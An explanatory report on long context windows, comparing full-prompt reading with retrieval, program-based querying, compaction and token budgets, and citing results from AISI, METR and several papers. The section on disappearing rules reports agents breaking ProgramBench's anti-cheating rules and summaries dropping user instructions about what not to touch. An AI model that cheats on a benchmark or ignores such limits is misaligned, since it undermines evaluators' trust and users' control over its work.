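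| | Many examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Every question | Training, before the first question |
| How long it lasts | While the examples are in the prompt | Until someone replaces the weights |
| Other abilities | The weights keep them | The model may lose some |
| Who can do it | Anyone who can send a long prompt | Someone with the weights, or a customer whose provider offers it |
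| What it leaves behind | Text, if anyone keeps a log | A new set of weights |

The last two rows matter for oversight. A provider that offers fine-tuning can inspect the training data and test the new model before anyone uses it. Prompting produces no new model to test, and a user can change what the model does from one request to the next. If the user runs an open model on their own computer, nobody else has to see the examples.

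### Compressing the examples

One way to cut the cost per question is to compress the examples. Khatri, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning*, present a method called MemCom:

1. A copy of the model reads all the examples.
2. A second copy processes a much smaller number of placeholder tokens. At each layer, these collect information from the first copy's representation of the examples.
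3. The original model, with its weights unchanged, attends to the results as if they were earlier text.

The researchers compressed 6,000 tokens of examples to 768 for Mistral 7B. On the banking task, the model scored 83.5% with all the examples and 75.4% with the compressed version. With as many uncompressed examples as fit in 768 tokens, it scored 54.1%.

That leaves about ten tokens for each of the 77 categories. The compressed version probably can't preserve every example in full, so the model may be comparing the question with a summary of each category. If so, the model can sort questions without copying from individual examples, even if it does copy from them when it has them.

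Compression worked badly for translation from languages with little text, where the model needs the exact words. On one of four sorting tasks, compression with the smaller Gemma 2 2B also did worse than using fewer examples. Training the compressor took 80 to 160 billion tokens of ordinary text, and it would take more for longer prompts.

### Training on the prompt itself

Test-time training goes further and changes the weights while the model reads. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model whose attention reaches back only about 8,000 tokens. It reads the text in batches of about 1,000 tokens, predicts each token from those before it, and then updates some of its weights:

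new weights = old weights − η × average gradient of the prediction error

The gradient shows how the error would change with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The updates change only some feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the model. Each of these layers has a second feed-forward layer beside it that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in its original training. Once attention can no longer reach a piece of text, the model retains only what the updates have stored from it in the weights.

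Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for this, so Tandon and colleagues ran the same updates on every training text and chose starting weights that gave good predictions afterward. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way predicted the text of books slightly better than one with full attention at every length up to 128,000 tokens. At that length, it also processed the prompt 2.7 times as fast. Most of its advantage in prediction came from the early part of each text, and some appeared before the first update, so the result doesn't show that the model learned more from distant text.

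It recalled details very poorly. On the simplest planted-sentence test at 128,000 tokens, it found the sentence 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention. Its attention covered about a sixteenth of the text, or 6%, so it apparently found only sentences within that span. A large difference between learning from a prompt and training on it is that ordinary attention keeps every token available for lookup, while training preserves what helps to predict more text of the same kind.

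Training was also 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary model on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the training. Newer designs may lose less detail. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) reports scores over 90% on a simple test of finding a planted sentence, in texts eight times as long as those used in training, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. If large models adopt the method, each long prompt will produce its own weights, and a safety test of the released model will cover only its starting weights.

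## What changes when a whole codebase or body of literature fits in the prompt?

A model with a whole collection in its prompt can connect passages that a search would not have brought together, and it can answer questions that don't indicate what to search for. In controlled comparisons, including the whole collection helps with questions that combine facts from a small set of documents. To fix a bug, a model usually needs only the right few files. When the task is to compare thousands of entries with one another, models do best when they query the text with a program.

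### What fits

A line of code takes about 10 to 20 tokens, and a scientific paper of 9,000 words takes about 12,000.

| Material | Size | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Small library | 13,000 lines | 130,000 to 260,000 |
| Large project | 500,000 lines | 5 to 10 million |
| Linux kernel | about 40 million lines | 400 to 800 million |
| Short literature review | 50 papers | 600,000 |
| Large literature review | 300 papers | 3.6 million |

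A million-token window can hold a small software library, but the Linux kernel would need hundreds of such windows. The same window can hold about 80 papers or 3,000 abstracts of 250 words. That many abstracts is enough for the first stage of many reviews, when researchers decide which papers to read in full.

*Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 98% of the repositories on GitHub (collections of a project's code and related files) would fit in two million tokens. Widely used projects are much larger. The codebases in SWE-bench, a common test of fixing real bugs in Python projects, average 438,000 lines without their tests, according to *Skip the Compressor* (Yang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). Only 21% of the tasks in SWE-bench's Verified version come with a repository that fits in two million tokens. Jiang and colleagues raised this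 to 85% by removing tests, comments, documentation and files in languages other than Python.

In April 2025, Willison put the whole repository of his command-line tool LLM into a prompt for Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with a discussion of a planned redesign, and asked for code. The prompt was 202,680 tokens long, and the run would have cost 63 cents at the paid rate. The answer included points he hadn't considered, such as the need to convert old database records, and he thought the code looked like a solid start. The example shows that trying this had become cheap and easy, but a single run can't show how often it works.

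### What a search can miss

The usual alternative is retrieval, which searches the collection and puts only the passages it finds into the prompt. A program cuts the documents into short passages and turns each one into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so the program also turns the question into an embedding and picks the passages whose embeddings are nearest to it.

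Suppose one file in a program writes dates with the day first, and a distant file reads them with the month first. A search based on a customer's complaint about wrong invoices could easily miss both files, because the complaint may not resemble either. A model with the whole program in its prompt has a chance to notice the mismatch. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know which of 50 papers contradict each other doesn't yet know what the papers disagree about, and so doesn't know what to search for.

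When an answer needs several facts, retrieval also often misses some of them. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested retrieval on 609 news articles, with questions that each needed two to four facts from different articles. The ten top-ranked passages contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

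Probability explains much of this gap. If a search has an independent 58% chance of finding each of two facts, it finds at least one 82% of the time but both only a third of the time. With three facts, a search that finds at least one 82% of the time finds all three only 8% of the time.

Returning more passages helps, but the search then shortens the prompt much less. In another test by Banerjee and colleagues, the answer depended on two sentences hidden in a million characters of fiction. The search had to return 217,000 characters, more than a fifth of the text, to reliably include both.

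### Documents: the whole collection against retrieval

Breunig recalls that at the end of 2024 many developers hoped larger windows would make retrieval unnecessary. Google DeepMind had tested this idea that June with LOFT, a set of tests from *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* The researchers put a collection of up to 128,000 tokens into Gemini 1.5 Pro's prompt and compared the results with those of a specialised system. For questions about documents, that system gave the same model the 40 best passages. For questions about databases, it had the model write a query, which a program then ran.

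| Type of question | Everything in the prompt | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Linking several passages (HotPotQA) | 75% | 70% |
| Linking several passages (MuSiQue) | 55% | 45% |
| Listing many answers (QAMPARI) | 44% | 55% |
| Listing many answers (QUEST) | 28% | 35% |
| Database questions (average of two sets) | 38% | 65% |

Each set had at most 100 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance. The pattern still makes sense, because a model with the whole collection in its prompt can follow a link from one passage to the next, a search program is good at collecting every passage on a topic, and a database query counts and averages exactly. The model's results with everything in the prompt got worse when the collection grew to a million tokens.

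The outcome also depended on the model. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) repeated LOFT's document-finding tasks with Llama 3.1 70B, and a simple retrieval system beat the full prompt on 10 of 12 sets. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes a similar split in earlier studies, in which Llama 2 did equally well with retrieved passages and whole documents, but the stronger GPT-4 did better with whole documents.

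In October 2026, Banerjee and colleagues found that GPT-5 got 86% of the news questions right with whole articles in its prompt and 60% with ten retrieved passages. This overstates the advantage of the full prompt, which held only the articles needed plus 20 others, while the search had to cover all 609. Those 609 articles come to 1.2 million tokens, too many for most context windows, so in practice someone would have had to narrow them down first.

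Their test on scientific papers is fairer because both methods worked from the same 11 papers. Each question referred to one paper by its first author or a few words of its title. The table gives average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 38 questions answerable from the papers, with retrieval supplying three paragraphs.

| Model | All 11 papers | Retrieval, better of two versions |
|---|---|---|
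| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.54 |

A gap of 0.05 is about two questions out of 38, but all five models did better with the full papers, and so did three open models on a larger set of 200 questions. With retrieval, the leading models wrongly replied that 24% to 40% of the answerable questions had no answer in the papers, compared with 13% to 18% with the full papers. Giving that reply more often helped on the 12 questions that had no answer, so the overall scores were about even.

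Part of retrieval's weakness here is fixable. A paragraph retrieved on its own doesn't show which paper it came from, which matters when the question is about one particular paper. When the researchers added the paper's title and abstract to the retrieved paragraphs, four of the five models improved. Retrieving three paragraphs also gives the models very little text. Banerjee and colleagues caution that their tests don't capture the full complexity of legal, scientific or medical work.

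### Code: the whole repository in the prompt

Jiang and colleagues tried to replace a coding agent's search tools with a long prompt. They gave Gemini the repository and a bug report, and asked it to restate the relevant code, reason step by step and write a fix. If a repository was too large for the prompt, the model first ranked the files by name, and the researchers left out the lowest-ranked ones. The model wrote eight fixes for each bug, and the researchers chose one by running tests and taking a vote.

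| Method on SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository in the prompt | 38.0% | 50.8% | |
| Agentless (fixed sequence of search and repair steps) | 32.0% | 47.8% | 45.2% |
| CodeAct (agent that searches and opens files) | 18.8% | 46.4% | 58.0% |

With the same model, the long prompt did at least as well as searching, but it cost about $2.60 per bug, compared with $0.25 for Agentless and $0.87 for CodeAct. The best result in the table came from a stronger programming model that searched. Agentless also chose among eight fixes, but the paper reports no such step for CodeAct, which may partly explain why CodeAct did worse.

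Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues (2025) got much worse results for bug repair in *LongCodeBench*. They gave models the files that needed changing, padded the prompt with random files from the same repository, and asked for a fix in a single attempt. They also asked multiple-choice questions about whole repositories.

| Tokens in the prompt | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
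| Questions, GPT-4.1 | 72.6% | 78.3% | 72.3% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| Questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.2% | 71.7% | 67.7% | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| Repair, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 22% | 24% | 12% | 7% |
| Repair, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 15% | 3% | | |

Performance on question answering barely dropped at a million tokens, but performance on bug repair fell steeply. The tests at each context length used different bugs and partly different projects, so some of the drop may come from harder bugs.

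Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 7% of the bugs at a million tokens in Rando and colleagues' test but 50.8% in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. Differences between the prompts probably explain much of this gap. When Jiang and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on a sample of 100 bugs fell from 32% to 9%. Rando and colleagues gave no such instruction, and they asked for fixes in a format that requires correct line numbers. GPT-4.1 solved only 1% or 2% of their repair tasks at every length, so length can't have been its main problem.

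### Does code still confuse models beyond 30,000 tokens?

The limit of 25,000 to 30,000 tokens that Paul Gauthier gave in January 2025, mentioned earlier, fits the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which repaired 29% of bugs at 32,000 tokens and 19% at 64,000. That limit was out of date within months, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well at 32,000 and 256,000 tokens. Models have since become much better at using long inputs, so the length at which bug repair gets worse has probably risen further.

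Gauthier's advice to give a model only the code it needs has held up better. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, removing comments and documentation cut the average prompt from about 2 million tokens to 1.4 million and raised the success rate from 27% to 32%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did better when the files to be changed came at the start of a million-token prompt (32%) than at the end (26%).

Yang and colleagues tested how best to fill a much smaller prompt, using GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on 300 recent bugs. Their method shows the model a list of file names and asks it twice which files need to change. It puts the files named both times into the prompt in full, followed by short extracts from related files. For each bug, the other methods got the same number of tokens as this one, an average of 14,000 for GPT-5.6 and 27,000 for Opus 5.

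| What filled the prompt | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files chosen by the model | 43.7% | 46.7% |
| Functions found by a search model trained for bug fixing | 43.0% | 45.0% |
| Code shortened by the best general-purpose compressor | 37.3% | 40.3% |
| Passages found by keyword search | 29.0% | 34.0% |
| The files that the real fix changed | 49.3% | 46.3% |
| The bug report alone | 8.7% | 13.0% |

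One bug report was about error messages, some of which lacked the "f" that Python needs in front of certain strings. Keyword search missed the faulty file and filled the prompt with the project's bug-report templates, because they used similar words. A compressor kept the file but deleted some of the "f"s and quotation marks, so the model tried to change a line that didn't exist. When given the whole file, the same model fixed the bug.

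The files changed by the real fixes came to about 12,000 tokens per bug, roughly 1% of a million-token window. Opus 5 did just as well with more than twice that much text, so moderate amounts of extra code did no harm. Yang and colleagues didn't test prompts containing a whole repository. They also gave each model one attempt and no way to open more files, so the results don't show how well a working agent would do.

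### How coding agents search

Most coding agents search for text and open files as they need them, so they can work on projects of any size, but they don't always search well. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compared two designs on 720 questions about 15 repositories of 13,000 to 861,000 lines each. In one, the agent searched an index of embeddings and could open files. In the other, a planning agent sent a second agent to explore the files with commands such as grep, which finds exact strings. The planning agent received only a summary of what the second agent found.

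Across four models, the agents with an index answered 65.2% of the questions correctly. Those that relied on a second agent answered 46.2% correctly and cost more than twice as much per correct answer. In the second design, 42% of failures arose when one agent handed work to the other, and these usually ended in a confident wrong answer. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the handover than about grep. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues themselves cite a study in which exploring files worked better than ordinary retrieval for finding the lines to change.

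More elaborate tools don't reliably help either. *ContextBench* (2026) found that five well-known coding agents were often worse at finding the relevant code than a very simple agent. In a small trial of 45 tasks, *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) found that agents did much better when they started with the correct files than when they started with search results.

### Querying the text by program

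Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep the long text out of the model's window altogether:

1. A program stores the text as a variable, and the model sees only its length and a short extract.
2. The model writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces, and sees a shortened version of the output.
3. The code can also send pieces to another model, for instance one call for every page, and store the answers.
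4. The model combines the stored results into a final answer.

The method is called recursive because a model can call itself, or a cheaper model, on parts of its input. The code can process thousands of pieces while the main model sees only a few results, whereas an ordinary agent with a search tool has to read everything it finds into its context window.

The table shows GPT-5's scores on four tasks. Its context window was 272,000 tokens, so some of the code tasks and all of the research tasks were too long to fit in it directly.

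| Method | Code questions (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research across 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | Sorting entries and counting them (131,000) | Finding matching pairs of entries (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 24 | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Text in the prompt, plus a search tool | 22 | 51 | 38 | 25 |
| Coding agent OpenCode, text in a file | 64 | 94 | 52 | 5 |
| Program without calls to other models | 58 | 88 | 36 | 44 |
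| Program with calls to a cheaper model | 62 | 91 | 56 | 58 |

On the two longest tasks, most of the gain came from moving the text out of the prompt, and calls to other models added little. OpenCode scored 18 on the code questions with the text in its prompt and 64 with the same text in a file.

The calls mattered more for the two shorter tasks, where the answer depends on nearly every entry or every pair of entries. The pairs task needed only 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of GPT-5's window, but the model still scored close to zero when it read the text directly. Its score rose to 76 with calls nested three deep. A larger window can't help with a task like this, because the difficulty comes from the number of comparisons.

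The method was also fairly cheap, averaging $0.99 per research question, compared with an estimated $1.50 to $2.75 for the cheaper GPT-5 mini to read all the documents once. But some runs cost far more, and the method depends on the model writing good code. Qwen3-Coder made more coding errors than GPT-5, and its score on the code questions fell from 66 without calls to 44 with calls nested three deep. A follow-up, *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026), makes the calls optional and focuses on choosing among several candidate programs.

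### Whether the window or the search explains the gain

One of Jiang and colleagues' experiments separates finding the code from fixing it. Gemini 1.5 Pro read the repository and chose six files to pass on for repair. It missed necessary files in 75 of the 500 tasks, compared with 119 for a search by embeddings and 88 for a combination of methods, so the long window improved the search. When Gemini also wrote the fix, it solved 39.2% of the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48.6% when it wrote the fix from the files Gemini chose. Claude reached 58% as an agent with ordinary search tools, so stronger coding ability and search tools made up for its smaller window.

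Subquadratic argues that searching a text or going over it repeatedly can lose information that a model reading everything would keep. But in its own figures, Savant has no clear advantage on programming, despite a context window of four million tokens. On DeepSWE, a test of agents that write software, Savant scored 66.4%, about the same as GPT-6 Luna (66.6%) and below Claude Sonnet 5.5 (71.0%).

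The strongest evidence for the window itself comes from the 11 scientific papers, where the same models answered the same questions with and without the full text. A researcher with 50 papers could reasonably put them all in the prompt and ask where they disagree. With 3,000 papers, the researcher would have to search first, or have a program send each paper to a model and collect the answers.

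## Does a larger window let an agent work for longer?

A larger window lets an agent take more steps before it has to shorten the record of its work. Window size doesn't determine how long the agent can work in total, because agents now routinely shorten that record and continue. In programming tasks, where progress is saved in files, shortening the record earlier or later has made little difference to recent models. Window size probably matters more when findings or instructions exist only in the conversation, because summaries often lose or distort them.

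### Window and token budget

The context window limits how much an agent can take into account at one step, while the token budget limits how many tokens it may use on the whole task. The budget is usually far larger because the model processes its trajectory again at every step, and those tokens count each time. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, estimate that 250 steps on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software changes, take up to about 16 million tokens. That averages up to about 64,000 tokens a step, most of which the model must have read at earlier steps.

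Suppose that each step adds k tokens to the trajectory. After n steps, the trajectory is k × n tokens long, but the agent has used many more:

total tokens used = k × n(n + 1) / 2

The table assumes 2,000 tokens a step.

| Steps | Tokens in the window | Total tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 130,000 | 4.3 million |
| 223 | 446,000 | 50 million |
| 500 | 1,000,000 | 250 million |

At this rate, an agent could use 50 million tokens without filling half of a million-token window.

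Compaction keeps a longer trajectory inside the window. Most agent programs do it in much the same way, according to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*:

1. The program that runs the agent tracks the length of the trajectory and steps in at a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the window.
2. It asks the model to summarise the work so far.
3. It opens a fresh context with the summary and an instruction to continue.
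4. The agent carries on, and rereads files when it needs details that the summary left out.

If an agent compacts its context at 130,000 tokens and each summary takes 10,000, a budget of 50 million tokens lasts for about 700 steps. Without compaction, the same budget runs out after 223 steps. An agent with a smaller window therefore gets more steps from a fixed budget, but it has to rely on a new summary about every 60 steps.

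### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and most of her colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens for each attempt at a task. Whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced the earlier steps. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and one correct answer was enough. In half of the runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right.

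The table compares the results at these budgets with those at the budgets that other evaluators usually allow.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
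| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains there varied widely between models.

AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* reports a more striking figure for software, where raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The two findings are consistent because most of the improvement comes at budgets that evaluators of these tests already use.

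Some of the benefit of a larger budget comes from the chance to try again. Later submissions raised scores by 10.4 points on TerminalBench and 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with the first submission alone. But splitting a budget among several shorter attempts helped least on tasks where the agent changes files or works in a running system, so a single long run seems to have value on those tasks beyond the extra tries.

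Cybersecurity tasks show larger effects. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, agents had up to 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction to stay within a fixed window. They needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, and models from November 2025 or later gained more than older ones. An attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

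The longest of these tasks is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens.

AISI also estimated time horizons for its shorter cyber tasks. A time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. Horizons also grew about 60% faster over the past year at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

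The estimates for the strongest models are rough, since few tasks are still hard enough to test these models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in this set with only 2.5 million tokens.

These experiments show that agents can do useful work that takes far more tokens than fit in one window, and that a run may fail only because the agent ran out of tokens. They don't show what a larger window adds, because AISI never varied the window size. The same models might have done better with a million-token window, or they might have been distracted by old material.

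### When a task outgrows a window

AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. These totals can be much larger than the context the agent needs, because it rereads its earlier steps at each new step and those tokens are counted again. At 2,000 tokens a step, an agent that uses 4 million tokens has a trajectory of only about 130,000 tokens. Many hour-long tasks therefore fit in an ordinary window without compaction.

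Some tests set work that would take a person weeks. In MirrorCode, from Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on this test and made progress that earlier models could not. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and rereads everything before it, a billion tokens would fill a million-token window about four times. An agent that compacted its context at 130,000 tokens would have to do so more than 200 times, but it could take about seven times as many steps for the same number of tokens. If window size affects how long an agent can work, the effect should be easiest to see in runs of this length.

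METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, has the best-known figures on the growth of time horizons. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks, most of them in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's horizons use a 50% success rate, so they aren't comparable with AISI's.

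ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human task times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year. The windows of leading models have stayed at about a million tokens since the middle of 2025, so larger windows can't explain most of this growth. Models got much better at using the same window, which probably helped, as did stronger reasoning and more training on long tasks.

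### Experiments that vary the context

The cleanest test would give one model the same tasks and budget with different windows. Salle and colleagues came close by raising the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Their agents reproduced the results of research papers (PaperBench), rebuilt programs (ProgramBench) and trained small language models (PostTrainBench).

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have million-token windows, did about equally well at every compaction threshold. At the 160,000-token threshold, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. At 380,000 tokens, the three models that regularly compacted each averaged two or fewer compactions per run. GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions.

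The older GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, did benefit from a higher threshold on PaperBench, where its score rose from 0.38 at the lowest threshold to about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The threshold made no clear difference to its ProgramBench score, probably because the agent's files contain almost everything it needs for that benchmark. Salle and colleagues suggest that newer models may write better summaries, or that models with million-token windows may have had more practice at continuing from a summary.

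The experiment was small, with three papers, two programs and two runs per setting, so it could have missed moderate effects. It also used at most 38% of the million-token windows. None of these studies compared a smaller window, such as 200,000 tokens, with a million-token window in runs long enough to fill both.

Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, tested much smaller contexts. Their method writes no summary and only cuts text:

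1. It keeps the task description and the most recent steps in full.
2. It deletes tool results of more than 500 characters and keeps shorter ones.
3. It shortens each older tool call to its name and main arguments, so that the agent can repeat the call if it needs the result again.
4. It cuts the model's older reasoning to 300 characters per step.
5. At the next compaction, it discards the previous compacted text entirely.

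The table shows the results for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a window of 256,000 tokens. Costs are averages per task.

| Context limit | TerminalBench, text cut | Cost | TerminalBench, summaries | Cost | SWE-bench Verified, text cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full window, no compaction | 59.2% | $0.40 | | | 73.9% |
| 32,000 tokens | 61.4% | $0.24 | 58.4% | $0.24 | 73.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 61.4% | $0.19 | 55.5% | $0.26 | 71.9% |
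| 8,000 tokens | 50.0% | $0.25 | 43.0% | $0.60 | 67.6% |

On TerminalBench, the agent did slightly better with a sixteenth of its window than with all of it, at half the cost, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Performance fell clearly only when the window was cut to 8,000 tokens. Most of the saving comes from rereading less text, because rereading is the largest expense in a long run even at the reduced price for cached text.

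Most of these tasks are short, however. Typical trajectories are well under 100,000 tokens by Nguyen and colleagues' figures, so they rarely came close to filling the window. The results show that an agent can do without most of its old tool results, but they are weaker evidence about work that needs a long history.

KernelBench is a better test of how long an agent can work. The agent repeatedly rewrites a GPU program to make it faster, and a single run can exceed a million tokens. Without compaction, 98% of Kimi K2.7's runs filled the 256,000-token window before reaching the 200-step limit, half of them by step 99. The table shows the average speed of the model's programs compared with a standard version.

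| Kimi K2.7 on KernelBench | Speed |
|---|---|
| 256,000-token window, no compaction | 1.30 times |
| Compaction at 128,000 tokens, 200 steps | 2.23 times |
| Compaction at 128,000 tokens, 400 steps | 3.58 times |

A larger window would help an agent that has to stop when its window is full, but the size seems to matter much less once the agent can compact its context. With the older Kimi K2.6 on a different GPU, the speedup was 1.85 times when the agent compacted at 200,000 tokens and 1.87 times when it compacted at 128,000.

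The method of compaction also mattered less here than its makers' account of summaries might suggest. With 400 steps, ordinary summaries reached 3.47 times at a slightly lower cost, although the makers argue that a summary can leave a model falsely confident that it knows everything important, so that it doesn't go back to the files. A sliding window, which keeps only the latest steps, reached 2.86 times and cost more than twice as much, because it repeatedly changes the start of the prompt and the provider can't reuse the cached text.

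### What a summary loses

An agent that fixes code leaves its progress in the repository. When an agent searches the web, most of what it has found exists only in its context. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how much this matters with 200 tasks in web search, coding and office work:

1. An agent solved each task three times out of three, and the researchers kept one of the successful runs.
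2. They stopped that run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.
3. One of twelve models shortened the history to about a tenth of its length.
4. The original agent continued from the shortened version, with no more steps than the successful run had left.

On average, the agent then completed 56.7% of the tasks. With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, it completed 68.5%. The averages were 74% for coding, 43% for web search and 32% for office work.

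Compacting the context later made search harder and coding easier. The last two columns of the table show the agent's coding results without a summary, using either the files as they stood or the original files.

| Point of compaction | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, files only | Coding, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
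| Halfway | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| Three quarters | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

Three quarters of the way through, the files alone raised the agent's score from 15.6% to 71.9%, and the summary added another 14 points. Early on, the summary didn't help at all. This is good evidence that the programming results from Salle and Nguyen's teams won't apply to every kind of work.

Summaries can also change how certain a finding looks. In one search task, the agent had to find two schools that merged in the 1990s into a new school with a Latin name. Just before compaction, it came across Emmanuel College, formed in 1991 when a girls' school and a boys' school merged. The name is Hebrew and the town was wrong, so in the original run the agent kept looking and eventually found the answer.

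After compaction, summaries from ten of the twelve models led mostly to wrong answers. The two fastest wrong answers came two steps after summaries that either had the heading "Answer Identified" or explained away the clues that didn't fit. All the summaries also treated the place as a gold-rush town, which was the agent's guess and wasn't in the question.

Across the benchmark, summaries that presented an open question as settled preceded 57% of the failures in which the agent stopped early and 46% of those in which it ran out of steps. When a summary left out something essential, the agent more often repeated work.

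Rereading a long history to summarise it can also help. In the longest search task, the agent had overlooked two results that pointed to the answer and still had no good candidate after 145 rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol connected the two results while summarising the history, and the agent then finished in 3 steps, compared with 49 in the original run.

The experiment makes compaction look worse than it would in ordinary use. Cutting a history to a tenth of its length is severe, and the coding histories averaged under 9,000 tokens, which no current agent would need to compact. The step limit is also strict. Even an agent with its full history might sometimes need more steps than the one successful run took, so the summaries probably don't account for all of the fall from 100%.

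Training can make a model better at compaction. *CompactionRL* (2026) rewarded a model for completing tasks and applied the same reward to the summaries it wrote during them. The model wrote more detailed summaries and did better on SWE-bench Verified and TerminalBench with the same maximum context. The gains did not reliably carry over to runs in a single window, so the model had partly learned to work across summaries, not just to program better.

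### Rules that disappear

An agent can lose track of the rules it was given without any change in its benchmark score. To prevent cheating, ProgramBench forbids the agent from copying the original program, using the internet, or basing its version on the original. In Salle and colleagues' set-up, these rules were in the first message, which compaction removed, so they stayed in the agent's context only if the summary repeated them.

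The first summary in a run left out almost one of the three rules on average. The tenth left out about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, because each summary built on an earlier one and nothing brought back a lost rule. The models omitted rules even though they had explicit instructions to include constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

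The agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't explain why they started. The cheating may even have contributed to the loss, if a model that is already breaking a rule is less likely to repeat it in a summary.

The researchers also examined 44 real programming sessions in which people gave instructions as the work went on. Of the 269 instructions, 81% survived into the next summary. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what the software should do, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The finished code shows what a user wanted built, but not that the user asked the agent not to touch a certain folder.

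A program can protect the original rules by copying the first message unchanged into every new context, as CliffCompaction does. An instruction the user adds halfway through would still disappear after two compactions. Avoiding that loss is probably the strongest case for a larger window in everyday work, because a session that never needs compaction keeps every instruction in its original words.

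### Learning on the job

An agent can go astray even when everything it has seen still fits in its window. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* (2025) notes that in Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending machine business, models sometimes went astray and lost large sums well before their windows were full. A larger window would not have prevented those failures, though newer models may go astray less often.

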